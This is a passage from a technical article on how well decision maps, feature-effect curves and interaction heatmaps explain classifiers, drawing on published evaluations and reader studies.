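$$x = \text{Dec}\big(p,\; z_p + \alpha\, e^{-\|p - p_s\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}\,(z_t - z_{p_s})\big).$$

Dec is the network that reconstructs inputs. The exponential makes the change strongest at the source, and $\sigma$ sets how far it spreads. In an example with three inputs and six classes, a positive $\alpha$ pulled the sheet toward the target and a negative one pushed it away, and the decision map changed in both cases. With one target, the measured dimension of the set of points the sheet could reach rose from about 2 to about 3.

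A third dimension helps only a little when the data vary in dozens of directions, and the reader has to know where to look. The method is easiest to use when people can see what a target is, as with pictures. In a study with 15 people, all could make a generated dog smile by choosing a smiling dog as the target, but most could not do the same for a cat. The study tested whether people could control generated pictures, and did not test whether a movable map helps them understand a classifier better.

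### Projecting Shapley values instead of pixels

Another response is to change which images end up close together. *ShapDBM* (Watkin, Archambault and Telea, 2026) estimates how much each pixel of each image contributes to the classifier's output, using Shapley values. It projects these values instead of the pixel values, so images that the classifier treats alike for similar reasons land near each other. The inverse projection still returns ordinary images, because the classifier needs them as input.

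Their main measure is map accuracy, the share of images whose dot lies on a pixel of the class the classifier predicts for them. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-4 contains four classes from CIFAR-10.

| Data | Classifier's accuracy | Map accuracy, pixels | Map accuracy, Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| SVHN | 95.3% | 25.3% | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-4 | 89.9% | 49.4% | 44.4% |

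On SVHN, the ordinary map was broken into tiny pieces, which made the classifier look unable to separate the classes, while the new map had large regions. The other datasets did not show this improvement. On CIFAR-4, both maps put more than half the images on the wrong colour, although the classifier was right about 90% of the time. Computing the Shapley values for SVHN took about 21 hours, but using a subset of 10,000 images took three hours and gave similar map accuracy.

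The SVHN map had separate regions for bright and dark versions of the digits 3 and 7. Watkin and colleagues filtered the images of both digits to keep only edges and retrained the classifier, which raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. But choosing which images to filter requires knowing their class. If they filtered the test images the same way, the filter would help reveal the class, so the gain would be weaker evidence for the map than it seems.

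The reconstructed images were poor, and on CIFAR-4 they did not resemble the originals. Watkin and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the sheet then shows how the classifier behaves farther from the data. This is useful for studying extrapolation, but less so for understanding how the classifier handles photographs, since the map's colours come from the classifier's responses to unrecognisable images.

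### When one sheet may be enough

A single sheet could be useful because most of the input space doesn't matter. Nearly all possible images are noise, and the results of Somepalli and colleagues suggest that classifiers do little of interest there. A sheet that stays near the data could show which classes border each other, whether mislabelled images have regions of their own, or whether one class splits into several groups. To check a sheet, people can map its distance to the data and measure how many predictions stay the same when inputs are reconstructed from it.

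The argument is weaker for questions about robustness. A sheet that passes through a photograph includes only two of the directions in which the photograph can change, and Paiton and colleagues found a nearby boundary in at least 50 directions. The data also vary in far more than two directions, so even a sheet close to every training image leaves out most of the ways a new image could differ.

### What the axes and colours mean

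The axes of a flat slice are directions in input space, so a straight line on the page is a straight line between inputs. A decision map's axes have no units or fixed meaning, so moving left may change the image in one way near the top of the map and in another way near the bottom.

Neither kind of map shows pairwise interactions between named features, because moving along an axis changes many features at once. The function $F = x_1^2$ depends on one feature and has no interactions. On a slice with axes $a$ and $b$, where $x_1 = a + b$ and $x_2 = a - b$, it becomes

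$$F = (a+b)^2 = a^2 + 2ab + b^2,$$

and the term $2ab$ is an interaction between the axes. The opposite happens with $F = x_1x_2$, which becomes $a^2 - b^2$. The features interact, but the axes don't. A map coloured only by class hides even more, since it doesn't show the scores from which one could compute a four-corner difference.

Colour is also easy to over-interpret. If a map of handwritten digits has a large bright region for the digit 3, the classifier gave high probability to 3 for the images reconstructed at those pixels. It may not do so for every image that would project there, because images that differ in whatever the projection lost can share a pixel. Brightness also doesn't mean that the classifier is right or was trained on similar images, since ReLU classifiers can be most confident far from their training data. To conclude more, the reader has to look at the reconstructed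 images, check their distance from the training data, and run the classifier on real images whose dots fall in the region. If no real images fall there, the high confidence applies only to the reconstructed ones.

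## How much of a model's behaviour the displays explain

People plot a network because they want to understand it, but even a correctly drawn plot can leave most of the network's behaviour unexplained. Decision maps are an obvious case, since their pixels cover only a thin sheet of the input space. For curves and heatmaps of named features, the argument that they explain a model has four premises:

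1. Added together, the plots reproduce the model's predictions.
2. They do so for inputs that actually occur.
3. A person who looks at the plots can work out what the model will predict.
4. The plots would look much the same if someone trained another model that predicts equally well.

The claim that the plots describe causes is stronger, and it can be false even when all four premises hold. Some readers make this claim, for example when they conclude from a rising blood-pressure curve that lowering a patient's pressure would reduce the risk.

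### Rebuilding predictions from curves

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, check whether one-feature curves reproduce a model's predictions on real cases. They read each curve at the case's own value, add up the readings and a constant, and compare the sum $g(x)$ with the model's output $F(x)$. They fit nothing except the constant, so the result depends only on the curves. The score is

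$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{E\big[(F - g)^2\big]}{\text{Var}(F)}.$$

A score of 1 means the curves reproduce every prediction, 0 means they do no better than the model's average output, and a negative score means they do worse.

If the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive approximation of the model, because each curve is a main effect of the functional ANOVA. The curves leave out only interactions, which are uncorrelated with every function of a single feature, so changing the curves could only increase the error. The $R^2$ of this approximation is therefore the additive share of the model's variance. For $x_1x_2$, with both features uniform between 0 and 1, it is 6/7.

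The theorem fails when features are dependent. In the earlier example where $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, the prediction for a real case is $x^2$, but the two partial dependence curves add up to a straight line. Their $R^2$ is 15/16, while the accumulated local effects (ALE) curves reproduce the predictions exactly.

Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real datasets with 270 to 8,192 cases, and nine artificial designs with adjustable correlations and interaction strength. They trained random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines, drew the curves from the training data, and scored the curves on held-out cases. Besides partial dependence and ALE, they tested SHAP, which uses Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each case. SHAP and LIME give a score per case, so Selbæk and Hammer averaged these scores within 20 bins per feature to obtain curves.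 The table shows the average $R^2$ on the real datasets.

| Curves | As drawn | After rescaling each curve to fit | With each curve's values shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

The last column is a check that the score depends on the shapes of the curves. The difference between partial dependence and ALE could easily be due to chance. SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 real datasets but was slightly worse on all five artificial designs with independent features, as the theorem predicts.

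Partial dependence curves therefore missed about 30% of the variance of these models. Interactions cannot account for all of that, since rescaling each curve recovered ten percentage points. Under the theorem, rescaling cannot help when features are independent, so the improvement indicates that the features are correlated. Selbæk and Hammer estimate that leaving the curves unscaled lowers $R^2$ by 1–2% for the correlations typical of tabular data. The loss appears larger on their own real datasets, where rescaling raised the partial dependence score by about 15%.

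The curves explained less of the neural network's behaviour than of the tree models' when correlations were strong. In the artificial design with a correlation of 0.85 between all features, the curves had an $R^2$ of about 0.54 for the neural network and about 0.9 for the two tree models. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that the network's outputs for combinations of feature values that never occur distort its curves more, but they did not test this. They also left out one dataset because the partial dependence curves for a support vector machine did far worse there than the model's average, so 0.702 is a favourable figure.

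The curves looked better when the target was the real outcome instead of the model's prediction, but predicting outcomes well is weak evidence that a set of curves describes a particular model. On the classification datasets, the sum of the partial dependence curves had an AUC of 0.890, against 0.917 for the models themselves. A linear model fitted directly to the data, without using those models, scored 0.883.

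An average score can also hide large errors for small groups. The earlier model adds 1 to the log-odds for older patients with high blood pressure. In the population where 45% of patients are in each of the two common groups and 5% in each of the two rare ones, the best pair of curves reproduces 10/11 of the model's variance, an $R^2$ of 0.91. But for the rare patients, who are older with normal pressure or younger with high pressure, the curves add up to 0.45, although the model adds nothing.

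### What heatmaps add and what they miss

Selbæk and Hammer tested only curves, so their results do not show how much of a model a set of pair surfaces would recover. They note that the theorem extends to pairs when features are independent. However, there are too many possible pairs to include them all, and selecting which to include requires fitting something.

To see what pairwise interactions can contribute, suppose a model adds 1 to the log-odds only for patients who are older and have both high blood pressure and a low P/F ratio. The three conditions are independent, and each applies to half the patients.

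| Displays | Share of variance reproduced | Sum for a patient with all three conditions | Sum for a patient with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three curves | 3/7 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Three curves and three heatmaps | 6/7 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| The model itself | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The heatmaps double the share of variance reproduced, although the effect involves three features. For some other three-feature effects, they reproduce none of the variance. An example is $F = x_1x_2x_3$, where the features are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. For any values of $x_1$ and $x_2$, the output is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so its average is zero. The same is true of every other pair and every single feature. All three curves are therefore flat, all three heatmaps are blank, and $R^2$ is zero. Changing any one feature always reverses the output, but a reader of the displays would conclude that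 the model ignores its inputs.

Slices would reveal the effect, as they do for the cancelling saddles described earlier. Another approach is to build a model whose curves depend on conditions. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces CALM, which gives each feature several curves and uses a small decision tree to choose among them. In its model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. This model closed 83% of the gap in error between a model with one curve per feature and a model with pair terms.

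A curve with two conditions, such as working days in the second year, can show a three-feature interaction. CALM could therefore represent $x_1x_2x_3$ exactly, with a rising or falling line for $x_1$ depending on the other two features. But its training method would probably not find this solution, because it accepts a split only if the split makes the feature's effects more uniform. Splitting on $x_2$ alone still leaves equal numbers of rising and falling lines on each side, so the tree would never start to grow.

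### The quadrilateral loss

A more general check is to measure how far a network is from being additive, including interactions among three or more features. Antonio Di Cecco does this in *The Quadrilateral Loss* with a version of the four-corner difference. Take two cases, $x$ and $\tilde x$, and exchange their values of feature $i$ to get $x^{(i)}$ and $\tilde x^{(i)}$. Then compute

$$Q_i = F(x) - F(x^{(i)}) - F(\tilde x^{(i)}) + F(\tilde x).$$

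As with the four-corner difference, $Q_i$ is zero for every pair of points in a box exactly when feature $i$ interacts with no other feature. If that holds for every feature, $F$ is a sum of one-feature functions.

For $x_1x_2x_3$, $Q_1$ equals $(x_1 - \tilde x_1)(x_2x_3 - \tilde x_2\tilde x_3)$. This is 4 or −4 for a quarter of all pairs of cases and zero for the rest, so the average of $Q_1^2$ is 4. The measure detects an interaction that none of the curves or heatmaps shows. Like the four-corner difference, it works for ReLU networks.

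Di Cecco also uses the measure to train nearly additive networks by adding $\lambda$ times the average of $Q_i^2$ to the training error. The table shows results for a small one-hidden-layer network that predicts California house prices in units of \$100,000.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Squared error on test data | Average $Q_i^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.370 | 0.855 |
| 0.1 | 0.378 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.012 |
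| 10 | 0.423 | 0.001 |
| 300 | 0.470 | 0.0001 |

The weakest penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the error by only 0.008. Removing the rest raised the error much more. Penalizing interactions also raised the error more in a larger network with two hidden layers, from 0.282 to 0.328 at $\lambda = 1$, probably because this network had learned useful interactions that the small network had missed.

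Across six datasets, setting $\lambda$ to 1 removed between 74% and 98% of the interaction. The error fell on two, wine quality and abalone age, and rose on the other four, though only slightly for bicycle rentals. When a dataset has few cases, some of the interactions a network learns are noise, and removing them can improve its predictions.

Two of the four corners used by the penalty are real cases, which is why Di Cecco describes it as applying only where there are data. The other two mix values from those cases and can be as unrealistic as the artificial records in partial dependence. For correlated features, part of the measured interaction may therefore come from inputs that never occur. The penalty also roughly triples the computation needed for training.

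### What people understand from the plots

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) asked twelve hospital doctors in Münster to review part of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The full model had 34 curves and 34 heatmaps. The doctors watched a ten-minute introduction and examined four curves and four heatmaps, half of which contradicted medical knowledge.

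Participants read individual values correctly 91% of the time and judged 83% of yes-or-no statements about the plots correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so 83% is consistent with knowing the answer about two thirds of the time and guessing the rest. They did about as well with heatmaps as with curves, although several complained that the heatmaps showed only weak signals without clear borders. Their median rating of their own understanding was "certain".

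The doctors' agreement on which plots to keep in the model was barely better than chance, at 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Hegselmann and colleagues think some doctors accepted imperfect plots and planned to treat the predictions with caution, while others kept only plots that matched what they knew. Two doctors could therefore read the same plots correctly and approve different models.

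Data scientists also overestimated what they understood. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave eleven of them an income model with planted faults. For one fault, the researchers replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average age, 38, which produced a sharp peak in the age curve. Only four of the eleven noticed a problem. One who did not said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

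Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, who saw either the plots of an additive model or SHAP plots of boosted trees. Those who saw the additive model's plots read them more accurately and found the task less demanding. But across both groups, only 1.9% could accurately explain the score axis of the one-feature plots, and nearly half misunderstood it completely. Many thought the axis showed the outcome or the model's prediction.

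The researchers swapped the feature names in some participants' plots, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Participants who read the plots more accurately, and those with more experience in machine learning, were less willing to deploy the model.

Only one of these reader studies compares heatmaps with a direct alternative. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects*, 25 people used both kinds of display and answered questions more accurately from CALM's conditional curves than from pair heatmaps. CALM's curves can still be hard to follow. For example, changing the hour can switch which temperature curve applies, so the prediction jumps in a way the hour's own curve does not show. The developers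 mark such places with a dotted line and an arrow.

The evidence that people can read these plots is therefore better than the evidence that they can use them to predict a model's output. Hegselmann and colleagues asked about one plot at a time, but predicting the full model's output requires adding up 68 readings. Correlated features make this harder. The model had separate curves for a patient's total coma score and for the components of that score, so a doctor would have to read several curves together to see the effect of consciousness. In *Gamut*, Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) found that professional data scientists often had to balance simplicity against completeness when they explained a model to others.

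### Models that predict equally well

Two models can have nearly the same accuracy and very different interactions. In the first two rows of the table for the quadrilateral loss, the errors differ by about 2%, but the average squared interaction differs by a factor of almost 12, so a typical interaction is about three and a half times as large in one network as in the other. A reader who saw the heatmaps of only one network could misjudge how much interaction is needed to fit the data.

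Researchers call the set of all models within a chosen distance of the best accuracy a Rashomon set, after a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same event. Suppose an outcome equals $b\,x_1x_2$ plus noise with variance 1, where each feature is independently 1 or −1. A model that predicts $c\,x_1x_2$ has an expected squared error of

$$1 + (b - c)^2.$$

The best possible error is 1, so the models within 2% of it are those with $c$ within about 0.14 of $b$. If $b$ is 0.5, every such model has an interaction between 0.36 and 0.64, and the heatmaps all show the same pattern. If $b$ is 0.1, $c$ can be anywhere from −0.04 to 0.24, so the pattern can disappear or reverse. The sign of a large interaction is thus more trustworthy than the sign of a small one. The range can be much wider when features are strongly correlated, because changes in one term can offset changes in another,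 as with the cuff and the arterial line.

Curves can be more stable than interactions. Di Cecco fitted additive models to the California data in four quite different ways, three with neural networks and one with small decision trees. The four curves for median income agreed over the whole range, and those for house age, latitude and longitude agreed wherever there were many districts. The curves differed mainly at extreme values of features such as average occupancy, where few districts constrain them.

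This agreement is weaker evidence for correlated features. The average numbers of rooms and bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, so part of one curve can move to the other with almost no effect on predictions. Di Cecco points out that the methods may agree on those curves partly because they all favour smooth shapes.

Di Cecco also tracked each feature's interactions during training to see whether the features with the largest interactions before the penalty took effect still had the largest at the end. After one run on each of four datasets, there appeared to be no relationship. After five runs per dataset, the average rank correlation was 0.25, but individual runs ranged from −0.26 to 0.81. Someone who ranks the interactions in one trained network to choose which heatmaps to draw could get a substantially different ranking from another run.

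### Asthma and pneumonia

A plot can be correct about the data and still be dangerous as medical advice. The best-known example is in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), where an additive model with pair terms learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This contradicts medical evidence. The usual explanation is that doctors regard such patients as high-risk and treat them faster and more intensively, which lowers their death rate in the records.

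Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die under ordinary care, compared with 12% of those without it. Intensive care reduces the rate for asthma patients to 8%. The hospital's records then show death rates of 8% with asthma and 12% without, and an accurate model will learn that asthma lowers the risk. Its predictions are correct as long as treatment stays the same. If the hospital starts sending asthma patients home because the model rates them as low-risk, 20% of them will die instead of 8%.

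All four premises could hold here. The asthma plot is an exact part of the model, the data include patients with asthma, doctors can easily read the plot, and another model trained on the same records would probably learn the same effect. None of this helps show what would happen if the patients were treated differently. Chang and colleagues therefore describe the patterns in their plots as associations and say that any causal claim needs a proper causal study.

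The asthma example also supports drawing the plots, because a doctor who sees that asthma appears protective can recognize the mistake before anyone uses the model. An unrestricted network could learn the same pattern without anyone noticing. But this safeguard depends on the reader already knowing the right answer. It works less well for a surprising heatmap of two laboratory values, because the doctors in Münster might not agree on whether the pattern is wrong.

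### Replacing a network or explaining it

One response to these problems is to replace the unrestricted model with a structured one, such as an additive network with pair terms. Its plots add up to its predictions for every input, so nobody has to estimate how much they leave out. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that people should use interpretable models of this kind for high-stakes decisions, because explanations added afterwards may not accurately describe the model.

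Selbæk and Hammer conclude instead that one can keep the more accurate, unrestricted model and still learn from its SHAP curves nearly everything that an additive model fitted directly to the data would have shown. In their tests, the unrestricted models had an AUC of 0.917, the additive model 0.900, and the SHAP curves 0.895. But their additive model had no pair terms, which in other studies closed much of the gap with unrestricted models. The similar AUCs also show only similar success at predicting outcomes, whereas a person affected by a decision needs to know how the model that made it treats cases like theirs.

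Structured models involve a trade-off too, because making them small enough for people to review reduces their accuracy. Hegselmann and colleagues trained an additive model with pair terms on 714 features, and it matched the best neural network on the same task, with an AUC of 0.872 against 0.870. But it had about 250,000 possible heatmaps. The version with 68 plots scored 0.850, and its plots are exact for that smaller model.

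A structured model also cannot explain a different network that is already in use. Two models that each classify 85% of patients correctly can still disagree on as many as 30%, so the plots of one may misdescribe the other in the cases that need explaining. Similarly, the curves of a network trained with the quadrilateral penalty describe that network, not the one trained without it. CALM uses an unrestricted model to decide where to split its curves, but then fits the curves to the real outcomes, so they do not describe the unrestricted model either.

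One can instead fit the structured model to the network's own predictions. The plots then describe the network only to the extent that the two models agree. A hospital that relies on these plots should measure that agreement on real patients, including small groups such as 20-year-olds with very high blood pressure. It should not use the plots to explain any prediction on which the models differ.
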